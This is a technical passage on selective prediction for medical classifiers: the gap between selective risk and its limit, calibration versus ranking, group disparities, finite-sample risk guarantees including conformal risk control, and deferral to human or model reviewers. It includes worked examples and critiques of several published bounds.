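Rabanser and Papernot present a theorem that the gap is at most the sum of terms for these sources, but the proof doesn't hold. Let a(x) be the true probability that the model's prediction on input x is right. Leaving sampling aside, the proof writes the gap as the sum of the ranking error, a term for the model's limitations, and the error rate of the best possible classifier on the cases used. As printed, the middle term is the average of

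a(x) − (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it is wrong).

This average is always zero, because a(x) is by definition the chance that the prediction is right.

The bound can also fail. Suppose a model predicts death for every patient, and every patient has a 40% risk of dying. At 40% coverage the limit is 100% and the accuracy is 40%, so the gap is 60 percentage points. The ranking error is zero because all the patients are alike. The best classifier would predict survival and be wrong 40% of the time. The theorem's own measure of the model's limitations is the average difference between a(x) and the probability of the outcome labelled 1. If that outcome is death, both are 40% and the difference is zero. The bound is therefore 40 points, less than the 60-point gap.

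Defining the model's limitations as the difference in accuracy between the best classifier and the model would make the bound true but nearly uninformative. This term and the term for random outcomes would then add up to the error rate on the predictions used, which is at least as large as the gap whatever the ranking.

An exact split has only two parts. Let A be the accuracy on the predictions that the system uses, and let A* be the accuracy it would have at the same coverage if it ranked cases by a(x). Then

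gap = (A* − A) + (limit − A*).

The first part is the ranking error. Even the best ranking by a(x) can't recover the remainder, because it depends on which likely correct predictions happen to be wrong. Neither part can be negative.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 700 have a 1% chance of error, 200 have a 10% chance and 100 have a 35% chance. Overall accuracy is 93.8%, so the limit at 90% coverage is 100%. The best ranking withholds the 100 riskiest cases and has an expected accuracy of 97.0% on the rest. If the hospital's score instead withholds 50 of those cases and 50 with a 10% chance of error, expected accuracy is 95.6%. This is 4.4 points below the limit, of which 1.4 are ranking error and 3.0 are the remainder, so a better score could close only about a third of the gap.

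The five sources are still a useful checklist, but a developer can't expect to explain the gap by measuring each one separately.

### Larger models and noisier questions

Rabanser and Papernot varied some of the sources in experiments. On artificial data and on images, the gap was larger for weaker networks and noisier labels. They also compared two sizes of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). The last two columns compare their results with a random ranking, using −a ln a.

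| Model and test | Accuracy | Gap area | Gap area of a random ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| Larger model, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| Smaller model, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| Larger model, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

They conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap. The gap does shrink when measured as raw area, but the larger model appears to be no better at ranking its errors (last column). It made fewer errors, and at these accuracies a more accurate model has a smaller gap even with a random ranking.

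For the smaller model on MMLU, the gap area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random ranking has an expected gap area of at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so the model's confidence was nearly useless for choosing which answers to withhold on the noisiest questions. Random outcomes may not fully explain this, because the researchers sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. The noisiest quarter may therefore also include questions with a clear answer that models confidently get wrong.

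### Why rescaling the scores rarely helps

Developers often improve calibration by passing every probability through one increasing function. If the function turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.7 into 0.6, the first case still ranks above the second. The system therefore withholds the same cases at each level of coverage, and selective risk and the gap stay the same. Rescaling does help a hospital that compares the estimated loss with the loss from withholding, because that comparison depends on the values of the probabilities as well as their order.

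In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) reports the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Self-adaptive training changes uncertain labels during training.

| Method | Small network: gap area | Small network: calibration error | ResNet-18: gap area | ResNet-18: calibration error |
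|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the small network's calibration error but barely changed its gap. The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter. Some of that reduction may come from higher accuracy, since an ensemble usually makes fewer errors than one network.

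Temperature scaling can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3 for one input and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. The top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the model is more confident about the first input. Dividing the outputs by 3 changes these probabilities to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order because a higher temperature gives more weight to the unlikely third class.

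Some calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives every case in a range of scores the same value, so the system can only choose among those cases at random. Rabanser's thesis recommends some methods that use bins or rescale each class separately to improve the ranking. In their later paper, Rabanser and Papernot advise against both techniques because other researchers found that they consistently made errors harder to detect.

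### Learning a ranking from past losses

A hospital with labelled cases can train an uncertainty score for an existing classifier. Franc and colleagues propose two methods, the simpler of which trains a loss predictor by regression on past losses. With unlimited data and no restriction on the score, the best predictor is the conditional risk (the expected loss given the input), which ranks cases correctly by definition.

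The alternative trains the order directly. The area under the risk–coverage curve is hard to optimize because calculating it requires sorting the cases. Franc and colleagues replace it with the SELE loss (short for selective classifier learning):

SELE = (1/n²) × the sum, over all cases i, of (loss on case i × number of cases with a score at least as high as case i's).

A costly error counts many times if it is among the most confident predictions and only a few times if it is among the most uncertain. Training uses a smooth replacement for this count, log(1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)) summed over all cases j, where sᵢ is the uncertainty score of case i. This sum is convex in the scores, and minimizing it raises the scores of costly cases relative to the others.

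Here are the two measures for four predictions, one of which is wrong.

| Position of the error, most confident first | Area under the curve | SELE loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.521 | 0.250 |
| Second | 0.271 | 0.188 |
| Third | 0.146 | 0.125 |
| Fourth | 0.063 | 0.063 |

Franc and colleagues state that without ties, the area is at least the SELE loss and at most twice that loss. The lower limit always holds. The upper limit holds if selective risk never rises as the threshold gets stricter, but it can fail otherwise, as in the first row. With 100 predictions and an error only on the most confident one, the area is 0.052 and the SELE loss is 0.010. A hospital planning to use only a few very confident predictions should therefore check their error rate separately, because SELE gives errors on those predictions much less weight than the area does.

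They also prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough score, both SELE and its smooth version are lowest when the score ranks predictions correctly. In their experiments, scores trained this way consistently beat common baselines and matched specialized methods.

How much a learned uncertainty score can add depends on how well the classifier's own confidence already ranks errors. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict a classifier's errors from its last layer. On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence grew during training when the classifier was a single network, but stayed near zero when it was an ensemble. The ensemble's confidence therefore already contained most of what the small network could learn about its errors.

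### Combining disagreement with the forecast

A simple change to a score can also improve the ranking without further training. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) tested this on a network that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The network gives each pixel a probability p of belonging to a vessel, and the system can defer individual pixels to a person.

For one uncertainty score, Maganti ran the network 30 times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and calculated the mutual information, u, among the 30 predictions for each pixel. The confidence-aware rule multiplies u by 1 − c, where c = 2|p − 0.5| and p is the forecast probability, so c is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 1 for 0% or 100%. If u is 0.05, a pixel with a forecast of 52% gets a score of 0.048, and one with a forecast of 92% gets 0.008.

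| Rule, using dropout | Pixels deferred | Error rate on the remaining pixels | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 0% | 6.58% | |
| One threshold on u for all images | 33.4% | 4.84% | 26.5% |
| Confidence-aware score | 10.9% | 3.37% | 48.8% |

The table shows that both rules deferred about half of all the wrong pixels, so the gap between their reductions overstates the difference in how many errors they caught. The global threshold also deferred many correct pixels. Only about 10% of the pixels it deferred were wrong, compared with about 33% for the confidence-aware rule. With the confidence-aware rule, a reviewer would have found roughly the same number of errors by checking about a third as many pixels. This fits the simulations by Bernardino and Aparicio, where ranking by disagreement alone sent reviewers to many confident and correct cases.

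The adjustment helped much less when the original score was better. Maganti also measured uncertainty as the variance of the predictions across flipped and rotated versions of each image. This score separated errors from correct pixels with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for dropout. A global threshold reduced the error rate by 55.1% by deferring 13.2% of pixels, and the confidence-aware rule achieved the same reduction by deferring 12.1%.

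The test set had only 20 photographs, and errors in neighbouring pixels often have a common cause, so the exact percentages could be quite different on other images. The confidence-aware rule is also unsuited to finding confident errors, because its score approaches zero as the forecast approaches 0% or 100%.

### Accuracy gaps between groups

Withholding predictions can lower the average error rate while serving some people worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this in five data sets of images and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In one data set, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to rely on the tube. It then tends to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may be undiagnosed and most in need of a correct prediction.

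The network can make such errors with high confidence, so a threshold withholds few of them. On the X-rays and two other data sets, accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the system withheld more predictions. It fell when the task was to predict hair colour from photographs of celebrities. Within the worst-served group on that task, the network's more confident predictions were more likely to be wrong.

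On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group when the system withheld half of its predictions. It rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a hypothetical one that kept the same number of correct and incorrect predictions but chose them without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst-served group, so using fewer predictions doesn't fully explain why the gap between groups widened.

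They explain the pattern with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when the prediction is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. Confidence is half the logarithm of the odds that the model gives its own prediction. Withholding uncertain predictions removes the margins closest to zero. Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves centred at 1, 0.25 and −0.25 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. The hospital uses a prediction only if the model gives it a probability of at least 88%, which corresponds to a confidence of 1.

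| Centre of the margins | Accuracy with every prediction used | Coverage | Accuracy on used predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

In the last group, more than half of the predictions are wrong, and the error rate is even higher among the confident predictions. If this group is small, selective risk for the whole hospital still falls. The monotonicity result can therefore hold for the hospital as a whole but fail for one group of patients.

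Making accuracy more equal across groups before withholding predictions can help. Jones and colleagues trained models with group DRO, a method designed to improve results for the worst-served group, and these models had similar accuracy across groups. Withholding predictions then improved accuracy in every group. To use this method, the developer needs to know each person's group during training, and hospitals may not have that information for the groups that matter.

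In later work, Rabanser describes how a lender could deliberately misuse deferral to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to give these applicants probabilities close to 50% while still slightly favouring the correct answer. The system then sends them to a slow review because they are "uncertain", and an audit of the model's accuracy finds nothing wrong. An audit of calibration can expose the scheme, because the model is right about these applicants far more often than its probabilities imply. The auditor needs labelled cases from the targeted group and proof that the reported probabilities come from the model the lender actually uses. Rabanser and colleagues provide that proof with a cryptographic method that keeps the model secret.

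## Guaranteeing a limit on loss from a calibration sample

An uncertainty score can rank cases well without showing how often the predictions that pass a threshold are wrong. To find out, a hospital can count the errors in a calibration sample, a set of labelled cases held out from training. The count gives a limit on the error rate, or on the average loss, among the predictions the system will use in future. This limit holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but it doesn't cap the loss for any single patient.

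### A threshold fixed in advance

Suppose the hospital fixes its threshold before looking at the calibration sample, and the system then uses 300 of the sample's predictions, all of which are right. If the true error rate among used predictions were b, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − b)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at b = 0.0099. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1.0%.

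If k of n used predictions are wrong, the limit is the value of b that solves

P(at most k errors in n cases, each with error probability b) = δ,

where δ is the allowed chance of failure, here 5%. Ten errors in 1,000 cases give a limit of about 1.7%, although the observed rate is only 1.0%.

The 95% refers to the procedure. If many hospitals followed it with their own samples, at most 5% of them would report a limit below their true error rate. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the future cases to be independent draws from the same population, so a change in the patient population can invalidate the limit.

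Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, also consider a simpler limit based on Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1. It adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed average. With no errors in 300 cases, it gives 7.1%, seven times the exact binomial figure, so they recommend the binomial limit for 0–1 loss. For other losses, they recommend a limit that gets tighter when the losses vary little.

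They also suggest using around 1,000 cases when the true average loss is 0.1 and a few thousand when it is 0.01, which should bring the limit within about a tenth of the true average. A few thousand is too low for 0–1 loss. With a true error rate of 1% and δ at 10%, a normal approximation shows that about 16,000 used predictions are needed.

### Choosing the threshold on the same data

Hospitals usually want to try several thresholds and keep the one with the highest coverage that still meets the target. Choosing a threshold this way makes the simple calculation too optimistic. At a true error rate of 1%, the chance of no errors in 300 cases is 4.9%. If a hospital tried ten such thresholds, each on a separate set of 300 cases, the chance that at least one had no errors would be 40%. Thresholds tested on one sample share many of their cases, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be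 well above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each gets a failure probability of 0.5%, and the limit for no errors in 300 cases rises from 1.0% to 1.75%. With 1,001 candidates, it rises to 3.2%. The correction is valid however much the candidates overlap.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes fixed-sequence testing. The hospital orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, typically from strictest to loosest. It then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first that fails the test. No further correction is needed, because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

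Testing the strictest threshold first can still waste the data. Certifying an error rate of 1% at 95% confidence requires at least 299 used predictions, even if none of them is wrong. If the strictest threshold uses only 50 predictions, it fails for lack of data and the procedure stops. A test on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, therefore excluded thresholds that used fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration predictions. The target error rate was 15%, which 25 correct predictions are enough to certify at 90% confidence.

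### The SGR algorithm

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives an algorithm, SGR (selection with guaranteed risk), that searches for the threshold automatically. Its inputs are a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled cases, a target error rate and a failure probability δ.

1. Sort the m cases by confidence.
2. Use the confidence of the middle case as the threshold.
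3. Count the errors among the cases at or above the threshold, and calculate the binomial limit with δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ.
4. If the limit is below the target, move halfway towards the least confident case still in the search range. Otherwise, move halfway towards the most confident.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, then return the last threshold and its limit.

For 5,000 cases there are 13 rounds, so each round uses a thirteenth of δ. The last limit can exceed the target, for example if the score ranks errors badly, so a hospital has to check the limit that the algorithm returns.

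The proof has a gap because it assumes that the 13 thresholds were fixed in advance. After the first round, the algorithm chooses each threshold based on the errors at earlier ones, so a different sample could have led it to almost any of the 5,000 positions. A safe correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds that the search could reach. With δ at 5%, the limit when 300 cases contain no errors is then 3.8%, compared with 1.8% when δ is divided by 13. Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this increase.

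Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10 with about 5,000 cases each for calibration and testing, and with δ set to 0.1%. The last column below applies their formula to the calibration error rates they report.

| Target error rate | Test coverage | Test error rate | Published limit | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1.99% | 2.5% |
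| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% | 5.8% |

The published limits are too tight to guarantee with the stated 99.9% confidence. In the first row, the classifier made about 31 errors in 3,911 used predictions. A limit of 0.99% then has a failure probability of about 12%, even before any correction for the search. The system still performed well, with test error rates below the published limits.

Such a certificate holds for any confidence score, but a better score allows higher coverage. When the system used 60% of its predictions on ImageNet, the error rate was about 10% with the top probability as the score and over 20% with a score based on the variance across repeated runs with dropout.

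### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) guarantees a limit on the average loss, without a separate failure probability. The loss must stay between 0 and some maximum B, and it must never rise as the threshold gets stricter. Selective risk doesn't meet these conditions, but generalized risk does, because it counts a loss of 1 when the system uses a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise.

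With n calibration cases and a target α, the rule picks the loosest threshold at which

(sum of the n losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B is the maximum possible loss for the next patient, whose actual loss is still unknown. With 1,000 cases and a target of 1%, the hospital picks the loosest threshold with at most nine errors, since (9 + 1)/1,001 is just under 0.01. With fewer than 99 cases, even a sample with no errors can't meet the 1% target, so the system has to withhold every prediction.

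The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the n + 1 cases are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. If the hospital knew all n + 1 losses, it could pick the loosest threshold at which their average was at most α. The new patient is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so the expected loss at that threshold is at most α. The actual rule assumes the new patient has the largest possible loss, so its threshold is at least as strict. A stricter threshold can't raise the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

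For such losses, Bates and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ over calibration samples. They need no correction for the number of thresholds because the average loss can't rise as the threshold gets stricter. But at 95% confidence, the hospital in the example could allow only four errors in 1,000 cases instead of nine.

Neither version directly limits the error rate among used predictions. If the system uses a wrong prediction in 1% of all cases and its coverage is 80%, the error rate among used predictions is 1.25%. At 10% coverage it is 10%.

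### Why selective risk needs a different argument

Selective risk can rise when the system withholds more, because withholding a correct prediction shrinks the denominator. To express a target α for selective risk as an average over all cases, Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives each case a loss of

- 0 if the system uses a correct prediction,
- 1 if it uses a wrong one,
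- α if it withholds the prediction.

This loss averages at most α exactly when the error rate among used predictions is at most α. A stricter threshold lowers the loss from 1 to α for each wrong prediction it newly withholds, but raises it from 0 to α for each correct one.

Conformal risk control can fail badly when the loss can rise from one threshold to the next. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses an artificial example in which the last threshold has zero loss and all the others have the same average loss, above the target. The losses at different thresholds are independent. Suppose the target is 10%, the bad thresholds have an average loss of 20% and there are 100 calibration cases. With 100 bad thresholds, the expected loss of the selected threshold is 4.2%. With 1,000, it is 18%, because at least one bad threshold will probably appear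 to meet the target by luck. In real applications, losses at different thresholds are much more strongly correlated, so the danger is usually smaller.

Angelopoulos replaces the requirement that the loss only falls with a stability requirement. Stability is measured by comparing two average losses over the same n + 1 cases. For the first average, every case is judged with a single threshold chosen from all n + 1 cases. For the second, each case is judged with a threshold chosen from the other n. The stability parameter β limits the expected amount by which the second average exceeds the first. If the threshold chosen from all n + 1 cases has an expected loss of at most α, the threshold chosen from n cases has an expected loss of at most α + β.

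For withholding, sort the cases by confidence and let K be the largest number of places that the threshold moves when one case is left out. Only cases within K places of the original threshold can change between used and withheld, so at most 2K cases are affected. Each of their losses changes by at most the larger of α and 1 − α. Therefore

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1),

where E[K] is the average of K over samples. K tends to be small when the error rate crosses the target steeply as the threshold changes. If the error rate stays close to the target over a wide range of thresholds, one case can move the threshold a long way.

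With 1,000 calibration cases, a target of 10% and an average K of 5, β is 0.009. The paper's corollary then limits the error rate among used predictions to 10.9%. This leaves out a step, because β is an average over all cases, including withheld ones. The paper's own loss implies

error rate among used predictions ≤ α + β/coverage.

At 50% coverage the limit is therefore 11.8%. The omission matters most for systems that withhold a lot.

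In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. Accuracy on the predictions that were used was very slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% when the target was adjusted by β. Learn then Test, run at 90% confidence, withheld more predictions and gave more variable results.

The estimate of β came from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the calibration cases with replacement. Angelopoulos acknowledges that nobody has proved this estimate is reliable here. The theorem is exact if β is known, but the corrected method in the experiment has only an approximate guarantee.

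Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, avoid the problem by separating the decision to withhold from the control of loss. The system first withholds the predictions with the lowest confidence to reach a chosen coverage, without using any labels. For each remaining patient, it gives a set of possible diagnoses, and the calibration sample determines how large the sets must be. Adding diagnoses to a set can't increase the chance of missing the right one, so conformal risk control applies.

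The separation works only if the system treats the new patient in the same way as the calibration cases. In the exact version, the system recalculates the confidence threshold for every new patient from all n + 1 inputs. A faster version reuses one threshold and has a guarantee that holds with high probability. (The printed rule for the size of the sets rounds the allowed number of misses the wrong way. With 25 used calibration cases and a 5% target it allows one miss, which can lead to a miss rate of 7.7%. Rounding down fixes this.)

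### Error rate, coverage and utility together

A system can meet an error target by withholding almost all of its predictions. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore jointly certifies the average loss on used predictions, the coverage and the utility. Utility is the value of the cases where the system uses its prediction, minus a fixed penalty for each case where it withholds one.

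The hospital prepares a list of candidate settings from other data and chooses a minimum coverage. For each setting, the method assigns each calibration case its loss minus α if the system uses the prediction, and 0 if the system withholds it. The average of these values is at or below zero exactly when the selective risk is at most α. The method computes an upper limit on that average and lower limits on coverage and utility for every setting. Among the settings whose limits meet both the risk and coverage targets, it returns the one with the highest lower limit on utility. If no setting meets both targets, it reports that. All three limits for the returned setting hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

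The definition of utility is narrow. The value of a used prediction can't be negative, so errors affect the choice mainly through the limit on loss. The penalty for withholding is fixed, so it doesn't depend on whether the doctor who takes over makes a good decision.

On COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes, the method certified settings with coverage 22 percentage points higher than those certified by a method based on Hoeffding's inequality. On another image set, ADE20K, the Hoeffding method did better. Yu and Liu say the advantage appears only under some conditions, and give a formula for predicting when it will.

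Aldirawi and colleagues take a different approach to losses that can rise as well as fall. They keep the rule of conformal risk control and calculate how far the expected loss can exceed the target when there are m candidate thresholds. For losses between 0 and 1, the excess is at most

D = √(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

With 100 thresholds, D is 0.056 for 1,000 calibration cases, 0.018 for 10,000 and 0.0056 for 100,000. Doubling the thresholds to 200 raises D for 1,000 cases only to 0.061, so the number of thresholds matters much less than the number of cases. They also prove that the excess is of this order for some distributions, so a better proof couldn't remove it for this rule.

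To correct for the excess, a hospital would normally aim for α − D. The theorem then requires the last threshold on the list to have an average loss of at most α − D. Withholding everything doesn't meet this requirement, because its average loss is exactly α under the loss for selective risk. The hospital can instead build the loss with a lower target a, which keeps the error rate among used predictions to at most a + D/coverage.

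Suppose a hospital wants an error rate of at most 10% among the predictions it uses, with 100 candidate thresholds and 80% coverage. The table shows the highest error rate in the calibration sample that meets each method's requirement, with δ set to 5% for methods that use it.

| Method | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases | How the limit holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial limit, fixed-sequence testing | 8.1% | 9.4% | In 95% of samples |
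| Binomial limit, Bonferroni correction | 6.5% | 8.9% | In 95% of samples |
| Yu and Liu's joint certificate | 3.4% | 8.2% | In 95% of samples |
| Aldirawi and colleagues' correction | 2.8% | 7.8% | On average over samples |

For plain errors, the binomial methods are clearly better, and fixed-sequence testing is best if all the stricter thresholds also pass. The joint certificate needs more evidence because it also applies to coverage and utility and works for any bounded loss. The last method guarantees only an average, yet it needs the lowest error rate because its correction allows for the most variable losses possible. The stability correction could be much smaller. If β were 0.006, as on ImageNet, it would take up only 0.75 percentage points at 80% coverage, but that figure is an estimate from one data set.

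### Averages over samples and patients

The two kinds of guarantee can protect a hospital that calibrates only once differently. Suppose ten hospitals use conformal risk control with a 1% target. Nine have an error rate of 0.5% and the tenth has 5.5%. The average is 1%, so the guarantee holds. A guarantee with 95% confidence limits how often a hospital exceeds the target, but not by how much.

A 2022 experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows how much results can vary between samples. A network marked polyps in images of the gut, and the target was to miss at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the 10% target. Some of this variation came from the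 limited number of test images, but a guarantee about the average allows variation between splits whatever its source.

In an object-detection experiment by Aldirawi and colleagues, the test loss exceeded the target in about 48% of 3,000 splits under standard conformal risk control, and in about 1% with their correction. The corrected system marked an average of 8.7 objects per image instead of 5.1. Their theorem doesn't explain the drop from 48% to 1%, because it requires an average loss of at most about 0.29 at the last threshold, and the measured value was about 0.32.

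Neither kind of guarantee applies to each patient individually, because the errors could all fall on patients with the same rare disease. The hospital could certify a separate limit on the error rate for that disease, but a 1% limit at 95% confidence would require at least 299 correct predictions for such patients, which would take about a century if the hospital saw three of them a year.

If the hospital gets a disappointing limit, retrains the model and certifies it on the same cases, the stated confidence no longer holds, because the earlier result influenced the new model. Yu and Liu's method requires the model, the uncertainty score and the list of settings to be final before anyone uses the certification cases.

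### Limiting large losses

A certified limit on the mean loss constrains the worst losses only loosely. If the mean loss on used predictions is at most 0.01, then by Markov's inequality up to 2% of them can have a loss of 0.5 or more. The share reaches 2% when that fraction of predictions has a loss of exactly 0.5 and the rest have none. Under squared loss, a loss of 0.5 means that the model gave the outcome that occurred a probability of only 29%.

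A hospital that cares about such cases can count the used predictions whose loss is at least 0.5 and apply the binomial limit to that count. If none of 300 used predictions had a loss that large, the hospital can be 95% confident that at most 1.0% of future ones will. The same corrections apply if the hospital uses these cases to choose the threshold.

This is equivalent to controlling a quantile of the loss, the level that a given share of cases do not exceed. *Conformal Risk Control* uses the same conversion. To keep the 95th percentile of a loss at or below some level, its rule requires (number of calibration losses above the level + 1)/(n + 1) to be at most 5%, where n is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, at most 49 may exceed the level. The proof again requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so in this form the guarantee applies to the share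 of all cases with a large loss, counting withheld cases as zero loss.

Counting large losses works even for log loss, which has no maximum, but limiting the average log loss requires further assumptions. Bates and colleagues note that no finite sample can give a useful upper limit on the average of a non-negative loss if nothing else is known about it. For example, suppose 300 calibration cases all have a log loss of 0.01. If one future case in 10,000 had a loss of 100,000, the average would be about 10, yet a sample of 300 would include no such case 97% of the time.

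One remedy is to cap log loss by keeping predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. Another is to assume a limit on the standard deviation of the loss relative to its average. Bates and colleagues give a valid bound under that assumption, but the hospital has to know the limit or estimate it from a sample that may contain none of the rare losses that matter most. They also tried a bound based on a normal approximation, which failed far more often than it should have when very large losses were rare but possible.

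A guarantee also requires more calibration cases when the maximum loss is high. In an example by Bates and colleagues, missing a stroke on a brain scan has a loss of 100 and the mildest mistake has a loss of 0.1. To keep the average loss at or below 1, conformal risk control needs at least 99 calibration cases, even if every observed loss is zero. With a maximum loss of 10, it would need only nine.

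Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases. Unlike a quantile, it measures how bad the cases in the tail are. Suppose every case loses 0.01, or one case in 100 loses 1 and the others lose nothing. The mean loss is 0.01 either way, but the average over the worst 1% is 0.01 in the first situation and 1 in the second. Angelopoulos and colleagues point to *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022), which limits CVaR and related measures with high probability over calibration samples. In 2022, Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether a method like theirs could control CVaR on average over samples.

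Limiting the average loss over the worst cases takes a lot of data. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the distribution of losses in a sample can be from the true one. With 10,000 used predictions and 95% confidence, up to 1.2% of future cases could have the maximum loss without the sample showing it. If each of the worst 5% of calibration cases had a loss of 0.2 and the maximum loss is 1, the inequality guarantees only that the average loss over the worst 5% of future cases is at most about 0.40. For the worst 1%, it gives no limit below the maximum loss.

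## Deferring to a person or another model

A withheld prediction usually goes to someone else, and that person can be wrong too. The examples so far used the same fixed loss for every withheld case. But when a hospital defers a case, the loss is the reviewer's expected loss plus the cost of the review, and both can differ from patient to patient. The deferral rule below lowers average loss but doesn't cap the loss of any single decision, whether the model or the reviewer makes it.

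### The deferral rule

Let r(x) be the model's conditional risk on input x, e(x) the expected loss of the reviewer's decision on the same input, and k the cost of the review. Deferring replaces r(x) with e(x) + k, so it lowers expected loss when

e(x) + k < r(x).

Chow's rule is the special case in which the left side is the same for every input.

Suppose a hospital has 100 hard cases on which the model errs 35% of the time. Each error adds a loss of 10, and each review adds a loss of 0.5.

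| Who decides | Errors | Loss from errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 35 | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| A reviewer who errs on 15% | 15 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| A reviewer who errs on 40% | 40 | 400 | 50 | 450 |

Deferring to the first reviewer reduces the total loss by 150, while deferring to the second increases it by 100. Deferral breaks even when the reviewer's error rate is 30%. The first reviewer's loss is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 per case, the same as the fixed loss in the earlier table of 1,000 cases. Selective risk is the same with either reviewer because it excludes deferred cases. The error rates in Maganti's study of retinal images also excluded them.

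Whether deferral reduces errors depends on the reviewer's error rate on the deferred cases, not on all cases. A doctor who makes 40 mistakes on these 100 patients and 10 on another 900 has an overall error rate of 5%. Deferring these 100 patients to this doctor would still lead to five more mistakes than using the model, which has a 35% error rate on them.

The reviewer can also be a second model, in which case k is mostly the cost of running it. A developer can measure e(x) more easily for a model than for a doctor, because they can run the model on every labelled case. But two models trained on similar records may fail on the same patients, in which case deferring to the second model helps little, even if it is cheap to run.

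### Randomness and missing information

Suppose the model gives each of the 100 patients a 35% risk of death and predicts survival, and the 35% is correct given everything in the records. If nothing outside the records helps predict who will die, no reviewer can expect to make fewer than 35 errors. Deferring all 100 cases then adds 50 to the total loss without reducing the expected number of errors.

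Now suppose a doctor at the bedside sees that 40 of the patients look gravely ill. Their risk of death is 80%, and the other 60 patients' risk is 5%, so the expected number of deaths is still 35. The doctor predicts death for the 40 and survival for the 60, which gives 8 + 3 = 11 expected errors. Deferral now saves 350 − 110 − 50 = 190.

The model's forecasts are identical in the two situations, and so is every uncertainty score calculated from them. The hospital needs evidence about the reviewer to tell the situations apart. A reviewer with no extra information can still reduce losses if the model uses the records badly, but by no more than a better model could have.

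### Learning to defer

A hospital could estimate r(x) and e(x) separately and compare them. Learning to defer instead trains the model and the deferral rule together, on past cases that include both the outcome and the reviewer's decision. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced this approach. Earlier methods applied a constant penalty to each rejected case. The paper replaces that penalty with the decision-maker's actual loss, and proves that the two objectives are equivalent if that loss is the same on every case.

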